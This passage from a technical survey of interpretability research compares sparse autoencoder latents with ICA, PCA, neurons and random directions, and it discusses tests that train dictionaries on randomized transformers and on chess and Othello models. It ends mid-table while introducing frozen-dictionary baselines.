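where $a$ is the unit's activity and $\bar{a}$ its mean. A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0, and rare, extreme values push it up. For a unit with activity 1 on a share $p$ of tokens and 0 on the rest, $\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$, which is about 95 when $p$ is 1%. If a direction adds up 100 independent features of this kind with equal weights, its excess kurtosis is only 0.95. Mixing features makes activity look more Gaussian, so a search for non-Gaussian directions tends to find features that are not mixed. However, kurtosis measures only the shape of the activity. A unit that fired on a random 1% of tokens, with no pattern at all, would also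 have an excess kurtosis of 95.

### The 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared latents with all of these baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, and scored 150 units each from the SAE, the stream's coordinates, PCA, ICA and random directions. GPT-4 described each unit from five fragments of text. GPT-3.5 then simulated the unit's activity on ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random.

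Latents scored well above the baselines in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA, the best alternative, matched them in layer 4, the second to last. In the final layer, latents had only a minimal advantage. The coordinates scored no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues give the averages only in charts. For a sense of scale, the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31.

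The researchers suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given. Either problem could hide a real advantage for SAEs by lowering every basis's scores. But the result is equally consistent with SAE directions being no clearer than ICA directions in those layers.

Two controls make the early-layer result more convincing. A PCA direction is active on about half of all tokens, whereas a latent's threshold removes its weak activity. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the $K$ most active directions on each token, with $K$ set to the average number of active latents in an SAE with 512 latents. This closed only a small part of the gap. They also rescored every basis using only random fragments. All scores fell, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early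 layers.

In preliminary tests, the same researchers had seen that the mix of fragments can change the ranking. In layer 2 of the residual stream, latents scored no higher than the coordinates on strong and random fragments combined, but they beat every baseline on each kind separately. Some coordinates stayed highly active throughout passages full of numbers. The description "numeric values" separated those passages from random text, which gave a high correlation overall, but it predicted almost none of the variation from token to token.

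The preliminary tests also show why PCA components need to be sampled carefully. In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 principal components were highly interpretable and the rest were no more interpretable than neurons. Those 30 would make up 20% of a sample of the first 150 components, but only about 1.5% of a random sample of all components.

Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions got similar interpretability scores to larger ones, so high scores in this experiment did not depend on having an overcomplete dictionary. The larger dictionaries did explain more of the variance.

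A causal test on a larger model, Pythia-410M, used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". The researchers replaced the activity of selected latents with their activity when "Vanessa" replaced "Bob" in the sentence, then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the changed sentence. In layer 11, getting equally close took fewer replacements with latents than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity seems to matter more here than simply having a trained dictionary. The test did not include ICA.

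### Strongly active units on factual prompts

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later found a larger gap between latents and ICA. It examined the MLP activations of Gemma 2 models on prompts such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is". For each unit, GPT-4o-mini read the three prompts with the strongest activity, then predicted the unit's activity on six more, three chosen for strong activity and three at random. In Gemma 2 9B, latents scored about 0.64 on average, twice as high as ICA, the strongest baseline.

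The researchers also report each gap as a multiple of the scores' standard deviation:

| Latents compared with | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| PCA | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Random directions | 1.64 | 2.09 |

In a separate comparison, latents from the residual stream after the MLP block scored about 0.6, four times as high as neurons. Part of that gap arose because a single fact often strongly activated 20 or more neurons but fewer latents, and the extra neurons lowered the average. When Chen and colleagues ranked units by activity and scored them one at a time, the most active latents reached about 0.7, while the most active neurons stayed below 0.4.

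The researchers kept only units whose activity on the factual prompts exceeded 30% of the maximum, so these scores are not for typical units. The prompts also cover only a few dozen kinds of fact, so a unit that responds to one kind, such as official languages, is easy to describe. On more varied text, the same unit might also respond to other things. An individual score means little because it is based on only six test prompts. Two unrelated sets of six numbers have a correlation of 0 on average, but with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The averages are much more reliable because they cover many units.

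The ICA baseline is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues describe using FastICA, the standard algorithm, to find four times as many components as there are dimensions, but FastICA cannot return more components than dimensions. The twofold gap could therefore partly reflect how they fitted or selected the ICA components. They also describe the random directions as all at right angles to one another, which is impossible for more directions than dimensions.

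### Making ICA converge

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that researchers have underestimated ICA because standard implementations work badly on language model activations. FastICA first subtracts the mean and then whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has a variance of 1. PCA would have nothing left to find at this point, because it can only rank directions by variance. FastICA then rotates the axes to make the activity along each one as non-Gaussian as possible. A standard way to measure this for a direction $w$ and whitened activation $z$ is

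$$J(w) = \big(\mathbb{E}[G(w\cdot z)] - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\big)^2, \qquad G(y) = \log\cosh y ,$$

where $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For large values, $G$ grows only in proportion to $|y|$, so a few extreme tokens have far less influence than they would on kurtosis, which uses the fourth power.

The algorithm adjusts all the directions repeatedly until they stop moving. Let $\text{LIM}_j$ be a measure of how much direction $j$ changed in the last step. The standard rule accepts the result only if

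$$\max_j \text{LIM}_j < \tau ,$$

with $\tau = 10^{-4}$ in Liu and Han's tests. Language model activations cause trouble in two ways. Some tokens have extremely large activations, which distort the whitening. A few directions may also keep oscillating, and a single one is enough to make the whole layer fail.

Liu and Han made three changes. First, they divided each activation by its length, so that no token could dominate. Second, when the strict rule failed, they accepted a layer if 95% of its directions had settled, and marked the others as unstable. On one million activations for each layer of GPT-2 Small, these two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10:

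| Activations | Accepted layers, strict rule | Accepted layers, 95% rule as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Divided by length | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The third change was for layers that still failed. Liu and Han kept halving the number of components and trying again, down to a minimum of 16. Some layers therefore have fewer components than dimensions, so their components cannot represent everything in the activations.

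These results cast doubt on the 2023 ICA baseline. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard FastICA implementation. It converged slowly, so they fitted it to only about 4 million residual stream activations, less data than they used for PCA and the SAEs. However, Liu and Han ran their convergence tests on GPT-2 Small, not Pythia-70M, and did not repeat the automated scoring. ICA might have done better in 2023 with Liu and Han's method, but nobody has measured the difference.

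### Kurtosis of random, SAE and ICA directions

To check what the improved method finds, Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activity along three kinds of direction in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Activity was close to Gaussian along random directions, more heavy-tailed along the decoder directions of public SAEs, and most heavy-tailed along the ICA directions.

ICA ranks first on kurtosis, as expected, because FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not directly reward kurtosis. It suggests that the two methods search for related structure. However, the measurement probably understates how heavy-tailed the latents are. It uses the dot product with each decoder direction, which is rarely exactly zero, while the latent itself is zero on most tokens.

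### The expert audit of ICA components

Liu and Han next had experts label 150 components, 50 chosen at random from the converged components of each model. The experts labeled only the sign with the strongest activation. For each component, an expert read high-scoring examples and proposed a label. The expert then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that should not, and revised the label until it passed this test.

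| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The experts labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new sentence pairs and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

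Based on these figures, a determined expert can find a pattern in most ICA components. But ICA components may not be clearer than latents, or even than random directions, because the experts did not rate latents or random directions under the same procedure. Liu and Han do not mention blinding, and the second expert saw the first expert's label before testing it. A rater who expects to find a meaning and can keep revising it will succeed more often than one who reads a fixed set of examples.

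The choice of procedure could easily outweigh a real difference between methods. Ye, Suzuki and Inaba's blinded rater could interpret only 15 of 50 SAE latents from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, while Liu and Han's experts gave high-confidence labels to 43 of 50 ICA components from the same model. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies also sampled different layers and parts of the model. A proper test would mix ICA components, latents and random directions in one blinded sample and apply a similar activity threshold to all three. Otherwise, raters could recognize the latents by their many zeros.

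### Why heavy-tailed directions are easier to describe

Among the dictionary latents that Cunningham and colleagues scored in 2023, those with higher kurtosis tended to have better interpretability scores. The paper's text gives the correlation as 0.24, but its table gives 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.24 would explain only about 6% of the variation in scores. The correlation between variance and interpretability score was 0.02, which fits with PCA's weak results.

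Liu and Han offer an explanation based on how much context a component needs. For each component, they took the example that activates it most strongly and others of the same sign that activate it more than half as strongly, typically about 20 in all. They ran the model on each example's final token, then on its last two tokens, and so on up to 11, stopping when the component was again among the 15 strongest and had the right sign. The average number of tokens needed is the component's *effective receptive field*.

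A component in GPT-2 Small's layer 0 responds to the word "after". Its effective receptive field is 1.0 token and its excess kurtosis is 298. In the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", its activity on "after" was −22.4. When the researchers replaced "after" with "when", the activity was −1.0. A layer 8 component responds when a section header repeats the form of an earlier one. Its effective receptive field averages 7.7 tokens, and its excess kurtosis is only 23.

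In the three models, components with higher excess kurtosis tended to have smaller effective receptive fields, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component for a single word is near zero on almost all text and very active on a few tokens, which gives it high kurtosis. The word also appears in every strong example, so a person or a language model can spot it at once. A component that depends on earlier text is harder to interpret because the cause of its activity may be many tokens away or missing from the excerpt.

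The audit's published labels show a similar relationship. Of the ten components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, the experts labeled one with high confidence and called six unclear. Of the other 140, they labeled 126 with high confidence and called two unclear. One of those two, a Gemma component with an excess kurtosis of 75, responds to some apostrophes but not others. It often needed more context than the 11 tokens tested, which suggests that the amount of context affects how easy a component is to describe, separately from kurtosis.

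A greater need for context may also help explain why latents lost their lead in later layers of Pythia-70M. Liu and Han found that components in early layers mostly depend on one or a few tokens, while those in later layers more often need longer context. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the components that need the most context were often most common in the middle layers, not the last ones.

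This also means that a method can get better ratings by finding simpler patterns. Of the 150 components in the audit, 98 responded mainly to a particular word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. These components are easy to label, but they may not be the most useful for understanding how a model processes a whole paragraph.

### Probing and perturbation

Liu and Han also ran two SAEBench tests that do not depend on labels. They split each ICA and PCA component into a positive and a negative half, since SAE latents are never negative. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA has at most 2,304 components, while the largest SAE dictionary tested has about 16,000 latents. ICA also beat smaller SAE dictionaries in that layer, so its good results are not simply due to having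 fewer units to choose from.

This is fairly good evidence that a small set of non-Gaussian directions can hold much of the information that probes use. But small differences between methods mean little. Chanin found that a difference in accuracy between single runs of the original SAEBench probing test is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 when the probe uses one unit, or 0.012 when it uses five.

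In the other test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), ICA did better than public SAEs when the researchers removed a small or medium number of units, but SAEs matched or overtook it at larger numbers. At 500 units, removing ICA components did growing damage to the probes for other classes. Liu and Han's project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* (2026), attributes this to ICA's small number of components. Having fewer components may also help ICA when few units are removed, because fifty half-components are at least 1% of an ICA basis for Gemma 2 2B, while fifty latents are only 0.3% of a dictionary with 16,000.

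TPP is also a weak basis for ranking the methods. According to Chanin, repeated runs on the same SAE vary by 16% to 39% of the mean score when the test removes few units. When it removes 500, scores fall as an SAE is trained. ICA leads in three models, which makes noise a less likely explanation, but this consistency would not make TPP a valid test if it measures the wrong thing. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and advise against relying on TPP alone.

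### How far the two methods agree

ICA components only partly match SAE latents. For each component, Liu and Han found the public SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and most matches were moderate. The "after" component had a cosine of 0.44 with its closest latent, which was also the most active latent on the component's strongest example. A component for the word "water" had a cosine of only 0.10 with its closest latent, which was inactive on the component's strongest example.

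In a sentence about a visit to a bank, most SAE latents peaked on one token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". ICA components are rarely exactly zero, so a full description of one token's activation may take more than a thousand of them, while an SAE can describe it approximately with perhaps a hundred latents. The ICA description would be longer even if its individual components were as clear as SAE latents.

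## Training dictionaries on randomized transformers

To find out how much of a latent's clarity comes from what the network learned, researchers train an SAE on a network with random weights and score the SAE's latents in the usual way. Comparisons with neurons, PCA, ICA and random directions cannot show this because they are all made within one trained network.

Heap and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this kind and released it in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The first version says that random and trained transformers produce similarly interpretable latents. The abstract of the revised version, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICLR, says more cautiously that the scores are similar "in many settings".

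### What each kind of randomization preserves

The test used Pythia, a family of language models whose public checkpoints include "step 0", the weights before any training. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Everything |
| Resampled, embeddings kept | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix; embedding and unembedding matrices unchanged | Typical size of the weights; learned token vectors, in which related words can be similar |
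| Resampled throughout | As above, but embeddings and unembeddings are random too | Typical size of the weights; one fixed but arbitrary vector per token |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | Architecture and initial weight sizes; one fixed but arbitrary vector per token |
| Noise control | Learned, but each token enters as fresh Gaussian noise | The learned weights, without any link between a token and its vector |

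Training can greatly change the size of the weights, which determines how much each layer adds to the residual stream. On some measures, such as the total activity of the latents, the model at step 0 resembled the trained model less than the resampled versions did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the difference in weight size is the reason.

The noise control gives the score to expect when activations contain no information about the text. Activations in an untrained network do contain such information. In the noise control, a word such as "dog" enters the network as a new random vector each time it occurs, so no latent can respond to it consistently. Descriptions of these latents should therefore score no better than guessing.

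Heap and colleagues trained every part of the SAE in all five versions, whereas the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues restrict the SAE's training.

### Scores by metric and model size

The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each version, Heap and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents per token, using 100 million tokens. They did this for every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent and tested it by fuzzing, which means judging whether marked tokens fit the description.

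At every model size, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomized networks were much closer to each other than to the noise control's. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Scores fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but showed no overall decline in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network's scores fell in the later layers.

Heap and colleagues show the averages only in charts, but they also published scores for 16 randomly sampled latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. Each mean in the table is calculated from eight of these latents. Token entropy, explained below, is low when a latent responds to only one or a few different tokens.

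| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Resampled, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Resampled throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

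In the later layers of this sample, latents from all three random networks scored higher than those from the trained network. Eight latents are too few to establish a difference of about 0.1, although the trained network's scores also decline in the curves based on 100 latents. A researcher could not tell from these fuzzing scores alone which network was trained.

Some published descriptions raise doubts about the scores. One latent from layer 16 of the fully resampled network has the description "polite expressions of gratitude". Its five published examples all contain the word piece "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez", yet the description scored 0.946. Another latent, from a network that kept its embeddings, responds to the end of words such as "undaunted" and "haunted", but its description, which mentions the token "ol", scored 0.926. The scorer may have used something other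 than the description, such as the number of marks, though the one model Chen tested for this did not seem to use it.

Reconstruction measures also didn't clearly separate trained from randomized networks. Explained variance was broadly similar for both, but often far lower for the noise control. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that SAEs for Pythia-70M explained about the same fraction of the variance at step 0 as after the model was trained. The paper concludes that training doesn't make the activations more statistically regular. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because two sets of activations can be equally easy to reconstruct and still have very different structure.

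The similarity held across the SAE settings tested. For Pythia-160M, Heap and colleagues varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 and $k$ from 16 to 32, and the versions kept their relative order. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two models they tried. For Pythia-1B, a very small SAE with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar to those at the usual settings.

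### Why loss recovered fails on a random network

Another standard measure of an SAE is loss recovered, the extent to which a model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Let $\ell_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's usual prediction loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $\ell_{0}$ its loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

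$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_0 - \ell_{\text{orig}}} .$$

Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations and to 11.0 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers $7.2/8.0 = 90\%$ of the loss.

A random network has no predictive ability to recover. If it gives roughly equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, its loss is about $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.82$ whatever happens to its activations. If the loss is 10.83 originally, 10.80 with the reconstruction and 10.82 with zeros, the formula gives $0.02/(-0.01) = -2$. Small accidental differences determine this result, so it doesn't measure how well the SAE works. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the measure as meaningful only for the trained network.

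An SAE can therefore score well on loss recovered for a trained network and not for a random one, but the comparison would only confirm that the random network cannot predict text.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that equal scores were hiding different kinds of latents. A latent for one word is easy to describe, and an SAE could find it in a random network. A latent for a broader idea would have to respond to many different words. To measure the difference, they took the strongest examples of each latent and added up its activity on every distinct token. If $A_v$ is the total activity on token $v$, then

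$$p_v = \frac{A_v}{\sum_u A_u}, \qquad H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v .$$

$H$ is the latent's token entropy. It is 0 when one token accounts for all the activity and increases as the activity spreads over more tokens.

One latent from layer 24 of the fully resampled Pythia-6.9B is active only on the token "vegetables", so $p_v = 1$ and the entropy is $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$. Its description includes the word and has a fuzzing score of 0.960.

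A latent from layer 20 of the trained network responds to parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Suppose, for illustration, that half its activity is on one name, a quarter on another and an eighth on each of two more. Its entropy would be

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits},$$

the same as if it responded equally to about $2^{1.75} \approx 3.4$ tokens. Its published entropy is 0.639 and its fuzzing score is 0.900. Heap and colleagues' values are evidently on a smaller scale than bits, because they remain below 0.75 even for latents that respond to many different words. They are comparable with one another but not with the 1.75 here.

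In layers 16 to 28, all eight published latents from the trained network have a token entropy above 0.41, while all 24 from the three random networks are below 0.16. The two groups overlap in layers 0 to 12, where the trained network also has many latents for single words. In the larger samples too, entropy rises with depth in the trained network but not in the random ones.

High entropy doesn't make a latent meaningful, however. Entropy also averaged 0.52 in the later layers of the noise control, because its latents respond to unrelated tokens. The trained network differs in that some of its latents combine high entropy with a high fuzzing score. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse scores.

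Low token entropy can also be misleading, because the measure ignores context and so can miss some of what a network has learned. One of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. These latents would have an entropy near zero, even though each depends on the surrounding text. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that token entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is.

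### How single tokens can fill a dictionary

An SAE can do so well on a random network because it can assign its latents to individual tokens. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so an expansion factor of 64 gives 32,768 latents. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAE could use all its latents to represent the 32,768 most common tokens, one for each.

If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a common approximation, the 32,768 most frequent tokens make up about 96% of text. The SAEs for larger models have even more latents. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so its SAE has 262,144 latents, more than five for every token in the vocabulary.

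Random vectors are also easy to tell apart. Before the first layer, the activation for a token is simply its embedding, which can be written as

$$x = Ez ,$$

where the columns of $E$ are the embeddings and $z$ has a 1 in the token's position and zeros everywhere else. This is a perfectly sparse code with about 50,000 possible entries and only one active at a time. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. Even among 50,000 random embeddings, the closest to any given one will usually have a cosine of only about 0.2. A latent that reads a token's embedding and has a threshold of 0.5 would be active on that token and no other.

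Later layers blur this signal by adding the outputs of random attention and MLP blocks. But the original embedding remains in the residual stream, and with 32 latents per token, one can identify the token while the other 31 reconstruct the rest of the activation.

Averaging over latents makes such a dictionary look even better, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and both uniform sampling and automated tests tend to favor rare latents.

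The huge dictionary isn't essential, though. The small SAE for Pythia-1B had 4,096 latents, enough to give one to each of about 8% of the tokens in the vocabulary, and its auto-interpretability scores held up. By the same approximation, the 4,096 most common tokens make up about 78% of text, so latents for single tokens could still have been common.

The understandable directions in a random network can far outnumber its dimensions even though the network has learned nothing, simply because each input token has a fixed vector.

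### Do random networks preserve sparsity or create it?

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for their results. The first is that language is already sparse when it enters the network, and random layers preserve this sparsity. A single matrix multiplication preserves it because it changes the features' directions but not which features are active. The second is that random layers make activations sparser, or even introduce sparse structure where there was none.

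A matrix multiplication is only part of a layer, so the researchers tested the effect of a nonlinear function. They generated 10,000 points from three features whose strengths follow the Lomax distribution, which mostly produces small values and occasionally very large ones. A random matrix projected these features into two dimensions, where the points formed "arms", each dominated by one feature. The researchers then passed the points through a random two-layer network with ReLU. The arms were still visible in its output, with fewer points between them. This example supports both explanations, since the network preserved the structure and seemed to sharpen it.

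A larger experiment used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at a time. SAEs trained on these data recovered the original features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. After the data passed through the random network, the researchers could not check recovery because they no longer knew the correct directions. Instead, they trained SAEs with different penalties and recorded how much variance each explained at a given level of sparsity. For comparison, they repeated the procedure on Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation but no underlying features.

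Before the data passed through the random network, an SAE could explain the same variance with much sparser activity on the data with features than on the Gaussian data. Afterward, this difference was much smaller, and the random network's output was relatively easy to code sparsely even when its input was Gaussian noise.

A possible reason, according to Heap and colleagues, is that a nonlinear layer that makes the data less Gaussian may also make them easier to reconstruct with a few latents. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance, so in this sense it is the least structured. A good tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the input contained separate features.

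In the last experiment, the researchers trained SAEs on real word vectors, using GloVe vectors, which are learned from how often words occur near one another, and the embedding matrices of Pythia models. GloVe vectors had a smaller advantage over matching Gaussian data than the artificial features did. Both the vectors and the Gaussian data again became easier to code sparsely after passing through a random network.

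This result provides little evidence about sparsity in running text. Each word vector was one data point, so the experiment tested whether the vectors are sums of a few shared features. The code in $x = Ez$ is sparse in a different sense, because only one token occurs at each position. This holds even when the embeddings are random and share no features.

The noise control helps separate the two explanations. Random layers may well improve reconstruction, but they cannot connect activations to text when the input has no such connection. The interpretable latents in the random networks must therefore rely on information already in the input. Random layers could still make that information easier for an SAE to extract by creating or sharpening sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each explanation contributes.

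### A shuffled network that scored higher

Bricken and colleagues' earlier test on a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights seems to contradict these results, since they concluded from their own inspection that training creates richer structure. But the median latent from the shuffled network received a higher automated score than the median latent from the trained one.

They traced this to two groups of latents. They labeled a latent "single token" if the same token had the strongest activation in all 20 examples from its top activity interval. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they were more strictly tied to one token, even when their activity was weak. Claude could predict them easily. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about the same as polysemantic neurons.

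An invented example shows how the averages can reverse. Suppose single-token latents score 0.9 in both networks. Other latents score 0.5 in the trained network and 0.2 in the shuffled one. If single-token latents make up 30% of the trained network's dictionary and 80% of the shuffled network's, the averages are

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76 .$$

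The shuffled network wins overall even though neither kind of latent scores better in it.

Human raters still scored the trained network's latents higher. Many latents from the shuffled network scored 0, as the typical neuron had, and the rest formed a second group with higher scores. Even that group scored below the trained network's latents, partly because it got no points for effects on the next token. When Claude predicted those effects from descriptions, its median accuracy for the shuffled network was 50%, the same as guessing.

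The two studies largely agree about the automated scores. Bricken and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they sorted the latents by type and also examined their effects on the output. An SAE learns only from activations, not from how later parts of the network use them. If a latent's effects fit its description, that fit must therefore come from the trained network.

### Board positions in chess and Othello

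Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found a much larger difference between trained and random networks. They used two small transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The models received only lists of moves, so a model can represent that there is a knight on f3, for instance, only by working out the position from the moves so far.

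This setting gives researchers a list of features to look for. The chess list has $8 \times 8 \times 12 = 768$ properties, one for each type and color of piece on each square, and the Othello list has $8 \times 8 \times 2 = 128$. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, in both the trained models and versions with random weights.

They used two measures. For *coverage*, they turned each latent into an on-off detector by choosing a threshold and calculated how well it identified each property. Let $F_1(j, g)$ be the F1 score of latent $j$ as a detector of property $g$. For a set $G$ of properties,

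$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_j F_1(j, g) .$$

A dictionary scores 1 if every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

For *board reconstruction*, the researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that were right at least 95% of the time when they indicated a property. They then predicted the positions in another 1,000 games by assuming that a property was present whenever one of its reliable latents was active. The score is the average F1 for the predicted boards. These are the best results for each method:

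| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks' coverage is above zero partly because a detector can get a nonzero F1 by guessing. If a property holds at 10% of positions, a detector that is always on has an F1 of $2 \times 0.1/(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.18$. Reconstruction excludes such detectors because they are usually wrong, and it separates the networks much more clearly.

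The board-game results are compatible with those from Pythia. A latent can score well on auto-interpretability by following any pattern that has a simple description, including a single word or move. The board-game measures count only properties that a network must compute from several moves. Many latents in the trained game models also responded only to particular tokens, and an automated test might have scored such latents highly in both the trained and randomized networks.

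Linear probes trained on labeled positions score almost perfectly on the trained models, so these models contain almost all the information about the board. The best SAEs found much of that information but had no close match for many individual properties. An SAE can therefore do far better on a trained network than on a random one and still miss much of what the network has learned.

These measures depend on knowing which properties to look for. Researchers can list every possible piece on every square, but they have no comparable list for ordinary language.

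### Measures that tell the networks apart

Karvonen and colleagues later used the same test to judge other measures in the SAEBench test suite. They compared SAEs for layer 10 of Pythia-1B before training (step 0) and after. The SAEs for the trained network did better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly better on auto-interpretability and worse on targeted probe perturbation.

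A measure can pass the randomization test and still be unreliable. Spurious correlation removal distinguished the two Pythia networks but did badly in Chanin's later audit of the benchmarks.

Known concepts also separated trained from random networks in a study that did not use SAEs. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of a model's own coordinates and ran the same search on networks with random weights:

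| Model | Mean score, random | Mean score, trained | Features scoring at least 0.75 in the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to chance, and the paper attributes the random networks' scores above that to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. A search without predefined features found only one candidate in the three random networks, and it responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no obvious theme. These results may differ from Heap and colleagues' partly because the paper did not train a dictionary. A few raw coordinates cannot easily isolate one token among tens of thousands, but an SAE can learn a separate direction for it.

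Another approach measures computation instead of activations. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output. It adds a loss term that encourages the Jacobian between them to be sparse, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

The Jacobians were always substantially sparser for trained transformers than for randomized ones. Ordinary SAEs showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the new training method improved sparsity much more in the trained networks than in the randomized ones. Yet the latents it produced got almost the same auto-interpretability scores as ordinary ones. Jacobian sparsity therefore reflects something about learned computation that those scores don't measure. It doesn't establish that any particular latent has a clear meaning, so it complements descriptions of latents but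 can't replace them.

Another check is whether the same latents recur when training is repeated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in random seed. It counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. With a random network in place of GPT-2, detection scores were still high, but the latents did not recur.

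This is surprising if the random network's latents mostly represent single tokens, since a token's embedding does not depend on the SAE's seed. One possible reason is that the main experiments used only 16,384 latents, enough for about a third of GPT-2's vocabulary, so different runs could represent different rare tokens. The same pattern appeared within the trained network, where 39% of descriptions mentioned a substring for latents that almost never recurred, compared with 11% for latents that almost always recurred.

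## Training dictionaries whose own directions are random

Heap and colleagues found that an SAE can score well on an untrained transformer. A frozen baseline instead uses a trained transformer and keeps part of the SAE random. The activations still contain what the transformer has learned, so the test shows whether an SAE must learn its own directions to score well.

Korznikov and colleagues released the main study of this kind in February 2026 and revised it in November. If a frozen baseline matches a fully trained SAE on a measure, a high score on that measure is not evidence that the SAE's directions are the transformer's features.

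### What each baseline can still learn

The study uses three baselines:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
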